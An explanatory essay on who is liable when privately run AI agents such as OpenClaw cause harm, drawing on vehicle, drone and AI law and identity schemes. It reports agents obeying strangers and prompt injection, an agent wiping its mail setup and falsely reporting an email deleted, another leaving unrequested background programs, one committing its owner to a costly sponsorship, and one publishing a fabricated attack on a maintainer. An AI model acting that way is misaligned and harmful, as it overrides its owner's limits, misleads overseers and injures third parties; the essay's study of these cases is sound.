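# Accountability for AI agents owned by many individuals and cooperatives

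## AI agents run by individuals: how they work and why ownership matters

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools and accounts. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on liability for agents, gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference: the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking with no further human input. Companies run agents for their staff and customers. Since the end of 2025 private individuals have also run agents of their own, on their own computers and under their own accounts, and a cooperative or a group of friends could do the same. The owner of an agent is the person or group that sets it running for its own purposes and can normally stop it. When an agent like this harms a stranger, there may be no large firm to sue, order or inspect. There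 is only the owner, if anyone can find them. (Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person who acts on someone else's behalf. That person is a human agent; an agent, without the adjective, is the software.)

### The parts of an agent

The best-known software for running one's own agent is OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, a programmer, wrote it as a weekend project in Austria and published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. In February 2026 Steinberger announced plans to join OpenAI and hand the project to a foundation. OpenClaw reported in July that the foundation is an American non-profit whose donors include OpenAI. The foundation gives the code away under a free licence, and Steinberger still makes most of the technical decisions. The developer therefore sells users nothing, and anyone can download the code without giving a name.

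An OpenClaw agent needs a model, the agent software, a machine, some accounts, and instructions from its owner. The model is a language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's, that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The machine may be the owner's laptop, a second computer kept for the agent, or a server rented from a hosting company (the host). Hobbyists bought so many small Apple desktops to run agents in early 2026 that the Mac Mini sold out, according to *Agents Unleashed*. The accounts let the agent act in the world. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, the things the software needs to work as designed include passwords, the secret keys that programs use to log in to online services, and the browser's history and cookies.

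The parts work in a loop. The owner sends a message, often through an app such as WhatsApp. The software passes it to the model along with the agent's saved notes and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request, for instance to open a web page or run a command. If it returns a request, the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

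What an agent can do depends on its permissions, and OpenClaw's defaults are broad. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on the machine, read and write files, and message anyone its channels reach. By default, it runs commands for a single trusted owner without asking for approval, which the project says is intentional. Anyone who can message the agent shares its powers. The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the owner. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an access rule or a sandbox, which in practice leaves the risk with the owner. Commercial products can be stricter. According to The Information, Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a sealed-off part of the computer and, by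 default, asks permission before it edits files.

The agent can also act when nobody has sent it anything. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that first-time setup creates a scheduled job called the "Proactive check" (the "heartbeat" in earlier versions), which runs every thirty minutes unless the model provider sets a different interval. It runs day and night unless the owner restricts its hours, disables it or deletes it. A sample checklist in OpenClaw's older instructions has the agent scan the owner's inboxes for anything urgent; without a checklist file, the check still ran and the model decided what to do.

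Memory makes an agent more useful but complicates accountability. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes plain text files on the owner's machine: one for the owner's preferences, one for long-term facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. A background process, on by default, moves useful items from the daily notes into the long-term file. An owner can write "ask me before spending money" into these files, but OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy". Enforcing such a limit requires the approval settings or a sandbox. Because these are ordinary files, the owner can edit or delete them, which matters if they later become evidence.

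Owners mostly use their agents for mundane tasks. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school, and another that finds the receipt for an iPad and sends the answer to the owner's brother. Some owners have had agents trade for them, according to *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* (Asghar, 2026). Misjudgments get expensive when an agent commits its owner's money. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

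### A company's model or a model at home

An owner can get the model in two ways, and the choice decides which outside firms have any hold over the agent.

The easier way is to call a model over the internet from a model provider, the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. Rudolph explains that OpenClaw's setup looks for the owner's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, so many people can start without buying anything new. Every turn of the loop then passes through the provider, including the owner's message, the saved notes and the contents of the web page the agent has just opened. The provider can filter that traffic, refuse a request or close the account. If the agent has no other model to call, it stops.

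The other way is to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker's continued involvement. For comfortable use, OpenClaw's *Local models*, in a version from May 2026, recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent machine, at roughly $30,000. It adds that a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory can handle lighter work, but slowly. *Run OpenClaw with a Local LLM*, updated in August by NVIDIA, which sells such cards, is more encouraging. It allows half an hour for installation and first setup, plus the time to download the model. It recommends Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, for cards with 24 GB or more, and smaller models for cheaper cards. After the download, no data leaves the machine unless the owner connects outside services.

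OpenClaw warns that models run at home lack the provider's filters, and that small or heavily compressed models are easier to hijack by prompt injection. The cheapest home agents are therefore probably also the easiest for a stranger to take over.

| What the agent needs | With a company's model | With an open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model provider, at every step | No firm after the download |
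| Agent software | Download site, for installation and updates | The same |
| Machine | Owner's computer, or a host | Owner's computer |
| Internet connection | Internet provider | Internet provider |
| Messages, email, posts | The platform that runs each service | The same |
| Purchases | Bank, card or payment company | The same |

Judging by the table, the home agent is less independent than its enthusiasts suggest. It no longer needs a model provider or a host, but it still needs somebody's email service, website or payment network to reach a stranger. Firms that stand between the owner and the victim and supply something the agent needs are intermediaries. The home agent does avoid the model provider, the one intermediary that sees all of its work. The two arrangements can also be combined. OpenClaw offers a configuration in which the agent uses a company's model first and switches to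 a local one when the first is unavailable. An owner with that setting might not notice that a provider had cut them off.

### How many agents, and how many owners

Nobody keeps a register of agents or of their owners. The published figures are by-products of something else, and they differ wildly.

The most informative figure on agent ownership comes from a security lapse at Moltbook, a discussion site for agents only that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in early 2026. The site soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a key to the entire database in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. One table listed the agents' owners. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz alerted the site on 31 January, the last repair came early on 1 February, and Fortune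 (2026) reported the finding the next day.

The figure of 17,000 is more reliable than the figure of 1.5 million. Anyone could use a short script to register millions of agents, and the site could not check whether an "agent" involved an AI at all, so 1.5 million is a count of registrations and perhaps little more. The average of 88 has the same weakness, since a few people running scripts could account for most of it. The figure of 17,000 comes from a table of people with contact details, though one person could have held two accounts. It describes a single website as it was ten months ago.

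In the foundation's launch post of July 2026, OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week without explaining how it had counted them. That would make about 117 million new agents in half a year, which is hard to believe. The figure looks like a count of downloads. It works out at about 640,000 a day, and The Information had earlier reported more than 400,000 downloads of OpenClaw in one day, near a record of 500,000, based on records from NPM, a service that programmers use to fetch software. Downloads badly overstate the number of owners, because automated systems also download software, and owners download it again when they update. OpenClaw put out 106 releases in 230 days, by Rudolph's count, so one owner who installed every update could be counted more than a hundred times.

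The foundation reported that nearly 30,000 people signed up for OpenClaw's events in their first five months, though some of them may never have run an agent. The available figures show only that the number of owners at the end of 2026 is at least in the tens of thousands and could well be in the millions.

### Who pays, who can stop it, who watches

When an AI agent does harm, someone has to be monitoring it closely enough to notice, someone has to be able to stop it, and someone has to pay for the damage. This is easier when a single firm runs the agent, because a firm has an address, assets and usually insurance. Its engineers can switch off every copy at once, and a regulator can demand its records.

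Payment mostly falls under tort law, which lets a person who has been wronged claim money from whoever is responsible, even if the two had no contract. The most common tort is negligence, where the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the damage. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the maker of a defective product can be liable for an injury even if it ran its factory carefully. Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship. For example, an employer pays when an employee on a delivery round drives into a cyclist.

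The victim still cannot sue the agent itself. Courts hear claims against human beings and against bodies, such as companies, that the law treats as persons, and no AI system currently has that status. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship, but a court can seize and sell a ship. An agent owns no property, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing. Vicarious liability is also hard to apply, because it makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee committed, and software that is not a person cannot, strictly, commit a wrong. The agent's lack of legal status does not excuse its owner. Yao explains that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that its autonomy is a defence in itself.

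So the claim falls on people and firms, and the nearest person is the owner, who may be judgment-proof (have too few assets to pay what a court could award). Heyneman could not raise 24,000 francs, and an agent with a card number and a mailing list could do much more damage than that. Negligence is also harder to prove against an amateur. The foundation says many of its users had never written a line of code, and it is unclear what care a reasonable person with no technical training should take. Yao points out that a user cannot predict the steps an agent will choose, and a developer cannot predict the particular error a model will make. Yao would have courts rely on the log of exchanges between human and agent to decide who was at fault, but with a home agent, that log may exist only on the defendant's computer.

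Stopping an agent may require an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, with punishment for anyone who disobeys. Injunctions suit privately owned agents in one respect, because the owner can usually halt the agent with a single command. But a court needs someone to address the order to. NVIDIA advises owners to give the agent dedicated accounts instead of their main ones, which is sound security practice, though a victim may then learn nothing about the owner from the account name. Each order also reaches only one owner's agents. If Moltbook's average of 88 agents per owner were real, one order would still cover 88 agents on average, which favours pursuing owners rather than agents. But a fault in widely shared software could leave a court with thousands of owners in dozens of countries.

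Monitoring is the weakest check on agents run by individuals. A firm monitors its own agents, with varying diligence, and a regulator can monitor the firm. A private agent's owner has to do the monitoring. NVIDIA tells owners to review the logs and commands regularly, but they got an agent largely to avoid such work. In February 2026, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and according to Yao, its owner had not reviewed the post. A model provider might detect such behavior in its traffic, if the agent uses a provider. The platforms where agents post receive only the finished message, and the operators of Moltbook, a site built for agents, could not tell an agent from a person using a script.

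## Owner, keeper, operator, deployer: who counts as in control

Usually one person starts an agent, can stop it, gives it instructions and owns the computer it runs on, so nobody has to ask which of these facts makes that person responsible. But these roles can be split between people. Suppose a woman installs an agent on her old laptop to handle her father's bills and letters. She owns the laptop and has the administrator's password. Her father gives the agent its instructions and benefits from its work. Either of them could switch the laptop off, but only she could stop the agent from another city. If the agent emails a neighbour's bank details to a stranger, it is not obvious whether the neighbour should sue the woman or her father.

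The daughter legally owns the agent and has most of the power to stop it, while the father gives the instructions and takes the benefit. A firm normally has all four of these roles: it owns or rents the machines, its employees give instructions on its behalf, it keeps the profit, and its engineers can switch the agent off. A claimant can therefore identify the firm as the defendant even if they blame the wrong department.

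Legal title is the least helpful of the four for software. The owner of an OpenClaw agent has a copy of free code. The model belongs to a provider or is open-weight, and the email account is a contract with an email company. The owner may have title to the computer, but if it is rented, title belongs to the host, which may not know that the agent exists. The power to stop an agent has the opposite problem, because too many people have it. A model provider can cut off every agent that uses its model, but it would be odd to call the provider their owner.

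### What vehicle, drone and AI law look for

Germany's *Road Traffic Act* distinguishes a vehicle's owner, keeper ("holder" in the official English translation) and driver. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and has practical power over it. When a customer leases a car for three years, the leasing company owns it but the customer is the keeper. Section 7 makes the keeper liable for injury and damage from the vehicle's operation, even if the keeper was not careless. Section 18 makes the driver liable too, unless the damage was not their fault. Ownership alone matters little, and section 17 mentions an owner who is not the keeper only as someone who might claim damages.

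The keeper test suits agents fairly well because it depends on both who benefits from an agent and who has power over it, regardless of who legally owns it. It does not settle the case of the father and daughter, because he uses the agent but she has most of the power over it.

Drone law divides the roles between an operator and a remote pilot. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's rulebook for flying drones, defines the operator as any person or organisation "operating or intending to operate" one, which is close to circular. EASA's *Regulations on UAS (drone) explained* (2020), a set of answers from the EU's aviation safety agency, gives a plainer test, in which the operator owns or rents the drone and the remote pilot flies it. If a company offers services with drones, the company is the operator and its employee is the pilot, while a hobbyist is both. The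 version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* kept in British law requires operators in some categories to designate a remote pilot for each flight, with a separate duty for autonomous operations. No comparable rule requires the owner of an AI agent to name a person to supervise it.

The EU definition of an autonomous operation covers only flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Most agents would fall outside a definition this narrow. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs overnight, but he could presumably have stopped it if he had been awake. For drones that do fit the definition, EU law applies controls before the flight. EASA explains that they cannot fly in the "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation, because they require more technical checking than that category provides.

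The EU's AI Act uses a different word, deployer. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. The Act also uses the word "operator", but it covers everyone from the provider to the importer and has little to do with the operator of a drone. The definition of deployer does not explain "authority", which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used. On that reading, when employees follow their company's procedures, only the company is a deployer. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

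The deployer test depends mostly on who makes the decisions. In the laptop example, the daughter decided to deploy the agent and the father decides how to use it, so each has half of the authority. The Act would probably not regulate either of them.

### The exception for private use

Most people who run an agent at home are not deployers. Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts natural persons from deployers' duties when they use a system for a "purely personal non-professional activity", and the definition of a deployer also excludes them. The European Commission counts freelance work as professional, along with any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit. It never counts criminal activity as purely personal, even if nobody gains by it. Other unlawful conduct, such as a breach of data protection law, does not remove the exemption, although the other law still applies. In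 the Commission's example, a person who uses facial recognition at their own front door has no deployer's duties, even if they must give footage to the police.

An agent that sorts a family's email is plainly for private use, while one that answers a freelancer's clients is for professional use. Owners who have agents trade for them are harder to classify. The Commission can hardly have intended its wording to be read literally, because owners who regularly made a profit would then count as professionals and those who regularly lost money would count as amateurs.

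The exception for personal use has a limited effect. It removes duties under the AI Act but not the owner's liability in tort. The Act also reserves its heavier requirements for high-risk systems, and an agent that reads school emails is unlikely to be one, so its owner would have few duties even as a deployer. The exception matters more for the Act's outright bans, one of which covers using AI to manipulate people in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. A private owner who used an agent this way for purely personal reasons would seem to escape the ban unless the conduct was also a crime.

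Some owners may be unable to use the exception in Article 2(10). It does not extend to providers, and under Article 3 anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name is a provider. Putting a system into service can include doing so for one's own use, so a hobbyist who writes an agent from scratch might be a provider, though a separate exclusion for free and open-source systems could help if they publish the code. The exception also covers only natural persons, which rules out a cooperative that is a legal person, so a dozen neighbours who incorporate to share an agent could take on duties that none of them had alone.

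The European Commission's *Recital 13*, part of the Act's preamble, acknowledges that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. Yet the exception depends entirely on the owner's purpose. By contrast, EASA explains that its drone rules don't distinguish between leisure and commercial flying, but depend on the drone's weight and specifications and on the planned operation. That seems the better model for agents, because a stranger whose files an agent deletes loses the same files whether the owner was using it for work or leisure.

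### China's three tiers of decision

Chinese officials have approached control by classifying decisions rather than people. On 8 May 2026, the country's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an English summary of coverage by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, lists three tiers of decisions: those only the user may take, those the agent may take with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take on its own. The user keeps the right to know and the final say, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official of the regulator listed unauthorised actions and loss of control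 among the reasons for the guidelines.

The tiers would help with a case like Heyneman's. If only the user could commit to a contract of that size, an agent that did so would have gone wrong by definition, and the next question would be who built it or set its permissions. Everyday acts are harder to sort. The newsletter Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments or delete things on its own. In any case, private owners probably have no new duties yet. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners quoted in the summary of Caixin's coverage, describes the guidelines as a supporting policy document for governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms, with legislation to follow.

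A system of tiers also works only if the agent can tell who its user is.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from early 2026 with six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted command of their machines, and people could reach them through the chat service Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The paper defines ownership by power over the agent. The owner configures it, has administrative control of its environment, and can change or revoke its permissions. Anyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner.

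In the first case, a non-owner gave an agent named Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. It eventually offered to reset the whole account, asked for confirmation, and wiped the email setup on its machine without consulting its owner, who had to reinstall the mail server by hand. Ash deleted only the local installation, though Shapira and colleagues write at one point that it deleted the owner's "entire mail server". The messages were stored with the email company, and the owner found the email about the password still in the mailbox, although Ash had reported it deleted.

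Agents obeyed non-owners in many other cases. Doug and Mira did most of what a non-owner asked, including listing and transferring files. Ash sent another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but later disclosed the email that contained it, along with bank details. (The researchers had invented the owner's personal data.) When a researcher posed as its owner, Ash deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. On another occasion, it followed rules that a non-owner could rewrite at will, and removed people from the chat server.

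The agents also refused requests to forge the sender of an email, pass a malicious message to other agents, or alter stored emails directly. Doug turned down a request about files that Mira had accepted from the same researcher, then warned Mira about it.

The experiment shows that such failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. The researchers were trying to cause failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and the owners had given the agents far more access than a cautious person would. The software and the models are also about ten months old, and newer ones may do better.

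Two of the cases concern the owner's power more directly. In one, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the chat server. Ash agreed and had been promising to go for over an hour when a single message from its owner reversed that. In another test, two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure use), before the owner intervened. In both cases the owner could have stepped in at any time, but first had to notice what was happening.

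Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault for the lost mail setup but leave the question open. They consider the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set access controls, the developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the model provider.

### Hijacked, lent, shared, copied, sold and orphaned agents

German vehicle law has a workable answer for hijacking. Under section 7(3) of the *Road Traffic Act*, someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and permission is liable instead of the keeper, but the keeper is also liable if their own fault made that use possible. In the mail setup, the non-owner would be the first defendant, and the owner would join them if leaving the agent open to strangers counted as a fault. This is the best of the available tests, though it fits agents imperfectly. A car thief needs the keys, but anyone may write to an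 agent that answers email, so a court would have to decide where permission ended. Unlike a stolen car, a hijacked agent often stays on the owner's machine, where the owner can still stop it. That is a good reason to hold the owner responsible from the moment they learn of the problem. The rule also leaves the victim with nothing if the owner was careful and nobody can find the hijacker.

Lending is simpler, because the same section holds the keeper liable if they made the vehicle available to the user. Someone who lets a friend use an agent for a weekend still has the machine and the passwords and pays the bill, so they should remain responsible to outsiders. The friend would answer for careless instructions, much as a driver answers for careless driving. Under EASA's test, by contrast, whoever rents a drone is its operator. Treating the borrower of an agent as its operator would make sense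 if they took over the machine and the accounts for a year, but not if they only sent it a few messages.

On a family account, a parent may pay for the agent and hold the administrator's password while a fifteen-year-old gives most of the instructions. If control depended only on who gives the instructions, a victim would have to sue the child. Drone law is a better model. The European Commission sets a minimum age of 16 for most remote pilots but allows younger ones to fly under the direct supervision of a qualified pilot, and a supervised child need not be the operator. For the family account, the most sensible test is who has the power to stop the agent, and that is the parent. When two adults share the password, both have that power, and it may be fairest to treat both as keepers. The AI Act doesn't settle either case, because its definition of a deployer excludes private use.

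An agent can also start another agent, and then no human may have given the second one any instruction. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case on a smaller scale. A non-owner asked an agent called Ash to watch a file, and Ash set up two background programs with no end point and reported the job complete. The owner had not asked for the programs and might never have looked for them. When one agent starts another, the best test is probably who benefits, so the second agent belongs to the person whose purposes the first was serving. The European Commission reasons similarly about people, treating a company as the deployer even when contractors run the system on its behalf and under its control. But this test fails in Ash's case, because the programs served a non-owner's purposes on the owner's machine. The only useful test there is whether the owner can stop the programs, and it applies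 only once the owner knows they exist.

The buyer of an agent should normally count as its operator, just as EASA explains that the recipient who flies a gifted drone is the drone's operator. But unlike a drone, an agent can be copied, and the seller may keep a copy of its software and memory. The email and payment accounts may also stay in the seller's name, so the seller may still be able to send the agent instructions after the buyer owns the laptop it runs on. It would be better to treat the sale as complete only when the buyer controls the passwords and the seller does not. Until then, a victim should be able to pursue either of them. If the seller keeps a working copy, there are two agents with two owners, and a victim may struggle to show which agent did the harm.

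When an owner dies, their agent will often stop because the payments for its model and server stop. An agent that runs on a home computer may keep going until somebody switches it off. Legal title is the best guide to who is in control in this case, though it is unhelpful in others. The computer passes to an heir, who has never given the agent an instruction and may not want it. It would be harsh to make the heir pay for anything the agent did before they knew about it, but it is fair to expect them to stop it once they know.

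*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse hypothetical case, in which an agent earns enough to pay its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death. Nobody instructs it, nobody clearly benefits, and the heirs may never have heard of it. The host could switch it off but has done nothing wrong. None of the four tests identifies a defendant who ought to pay. The paper suggests giving such an agent limited legal personality, as maritime law does for ships, so that a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The usual objection that an agent owns nothing is weaker here, because this one has an income. But a court would still need a host, a bank or another intermediary to carry out the order.

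## Tracing an agent to its owner: drone registration and agent identity schemes

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a minor speed improvement on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Willison (2026) noticed a suspicious run of crab and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a reference to the AI agent software OpenClaw. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, then published an attack on him of about 1,100 words and linked to it under the closed request.

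Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. It accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

Shambaugh could not find out who owned the agent. People can set up an OpenClaw agent without giving their name, and Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, required only an unverified X account. He publicly asked the owner to contact him, even anonymously. In a later post, he asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This is a good test of who controls an agent, since only someone with access to its accounts can pass, but it doesn't reveal that person's name.

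After six days, the owner came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of reach. It also switched between models from several providers, so, as Shambaugh points out, no single company could see everything it was doing. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long, and when it reported a comment, they tended to reply "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they had left it running for six more days.

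Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the owner had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. GitHub recorded activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack about eight hours in. The long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched them, and their style differed from the owner's, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. However, the owner was anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time, and may have made up the configuration file they published.

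These odds are a careful guess by the victim. The activity record is good evidence that software was doing the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody had told it what to do, because an owner can send one line in the evening and leave the agent to work overnight. The 75 per cent also covers two different possibilities. The owner may have written the combative lines in the agent's personality file, such as "Don't stand down", or the agent may have added them while editing its own file. The owner said they did not know when that line had appeared.

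Better evidence is unlikely to turn up. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reported that the owner had deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had also found clues to the owner's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

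### From the act to the agent, and from the agent to a person

To hold someone liable for the attack, a court would have needed to connect the act to a particular agent, and that agent to a person. In the Rathbun case, it was easy to connect the act to the agent, because the post was on the agent's blog, the agent had advertised it from its own account, and nobody else claimed to have written it. But the agent could not be connected to a named person, even after its owner came forward, because the owner remained anonymous.

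Sometimes investigators can find a person but not identify the agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-weight agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The investigators have a person and an address, but the small agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. That agent identified itself in the logs only by a model name and a build number, and it may have belonged to the household, an outside mapping service or a malicious stranger.

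Arbel and his co-authors use "thin" identity to mean tying every action by an AI to a human, which covers both links. "Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with coherent goals, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. They illustrate the need for it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, no punishment will change Betty's behaviour. If each twin cares as much about the other getting what she wants as about getting what she wants herself, the law has to treat the pair as one. It is much harder to tell which case applies to AI agents, because an agent can copy itself, split and merge.

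They think thin identity alone will not be enough. A human owner may be dead, abroad or without assets a court can reach, and even an owner who can pay cannot check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent. They compare relying on the owner alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but never the employee. They propose the algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI systems run.

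The comparison depends on agents responding to legal penalties somewhat as employees do. That may be true of capable agents with money to lose. Such penalties would have done little for Shambaugh, because the agent that attacked him had no known assets and its owner could delete it at will. He lacked thin identity, which is the more urgent of the two for settling who pays and who can stop an agent. Arbel and colleagues also explain that thin identity won't come about by itself, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability, so even an honest owner has a reason to prefer an agent that is hard to trace.

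### What happened when America registered drones

Drones posed a similar problem a decade earlier. They are cheap, ordinary people own them, and when one damages property, its pilot is elsewhere. In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, ordered owners to register drones weighing more than 250 grams and less than 25 kilograms. A hobbyist gave a name and address, paid five dollars, and received one number to mark on every drone they had.

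John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the FAA's registration rule. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington decided that compulsory registration was plainly such a rule. The FAA offered to delete hobbyists' records and refund their five dollars. In December 2017 Congress restored registration through the annual defence act, and a year later it repealed the 2012 bar. Taylor won because the agency lacked the power to make the rule, not on privacy grounds. A regulator that tried to register agents under an old statute could lose for the same reason.

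A registration number on a drone helps identify its owner after a crash, but nobody can read it from the ground while the drone is flying. The FAA addressed this with Remote ID, a rule it issued in January 2021 and began to enforce fully against pilots in March 2024. During flight, a drone broadcasts a radio message that an ordinary phone nearby can pick up. The message gives the drone's position, height and speed, the time, and either its serial number or a temporary session code. It also gives the position of the pilot's controller, or the take-off point if the owner has added a separate broadcast module to an older drone. The message does not include the owner's name, but the FAA holds the record that connects the number to a person, and police can ask for it. A drone without this equipment may fly only in approved areas, except for hobbyists' drones that are too light to need registration.

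RaceDayQuads, a racing drone shop, and its owner Tyler Brennan argued that the constant broadcast was an unconstitutional search. The same appeals court rejected the claim in July 2022, reasoning that people fly drones in the open air and can expect little privacy about where a drone and its pilot are during a flight. The court left open a later challenge if police used the system to follow someone over a long period or to reveal what that person was doing in a private place.

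In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that state, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a way for them to look up registrations directly but had no timetable for releasing it. A police officer could therefore read a drone's serial number on a phone but had no quick way to find out who owned it.

Nobody can work out from the registration figures how many owners comply, because a hobbyist's single registration covers any number of drones and there is no count of the drones that were never registered. In January 2018 the government announced that registrations had passed one million, about 878,000 of them by hobbyists. In 2025 the FAA's total was a little over 800,000, with fewer than 400,000 hobbyists. Hobbyists' registrations expire after three years, and some of those people must have given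 up flying. Others moved to lighter drones. Manufacturers now sell popular models that weigh 249 grams, one gram below the registration threshold.

The 249-gram drone, built to stay just under a 250-gram registration threshold, is probably the most useful warning for anyone designing a register of agents. If the law sets a threshold by spending limit or number of messages, developers will offer settings just below it.

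### Number plates and the victim's point of view

Number plates are older and simpler than Remote ID, and in Germany they let a victim identify a vehicle's keeper without having to persuade the police to take an interest. A cyclist knocked down by a car, or a passer-by, can read the plate without equipment. Section 39 of the Road Traffic Act then lets a person with a claim arising from traffic ask the vehicle register for the keeper's name and address, and for the insurer. In the United States, someone who picks up a drone's Remote ID broadcast gets a number and a position, but has to rely on the authorities for the owner's name.

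Criminals copy license plates, and a plate identifies a car, not its driver. German law addresses the second problem by making the car's keeper liable no matter who was driving, so victims can use the register to find a person who owes them compensation. Without a similar rule, a register of agents might lead a victim to an owner who could simply blame the software.

Someone harmed by an agent usually has an email address, a username or a payment reference to trace it by. Any of these may lead to a person, but only through the company that runs the service. Agents also have no physical surface on which to display a registration number, so an identifier has to travel with each message or request. The service that receives the identifier has to keep it and show it to the person who was harmed.

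### How an agent could carry an identity

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the first detailed designs. Each ID consists of a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system (roughly one chat session with one user) and information attached to that string. The string would combine a code for the system with a code for the instance. The attached information might include the system's safety documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it. These linked IDs would have helped with the household in 2030, since investigators could have traced a vanished copy to its parent.

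In one of their examples, an agent collects recommendations from many websites and shows its ID to each. It malfunctions and starts spamming forums. The forums block it and send its ID to the company that runs the model. After receiving several complaints about the same instance, the company investigates and can shut it down and tell the user. A website acting alone could block an account or an internet address, but the agent could carry on elsewhere.

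A person or program that receives an agent's ID needs to be sure that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent rather than one that copied it. Encryption, digital signatures and a cryptographic tie between the ID and the agent's output can address these three threats, but they don't show whether the issuer is honest or careful.

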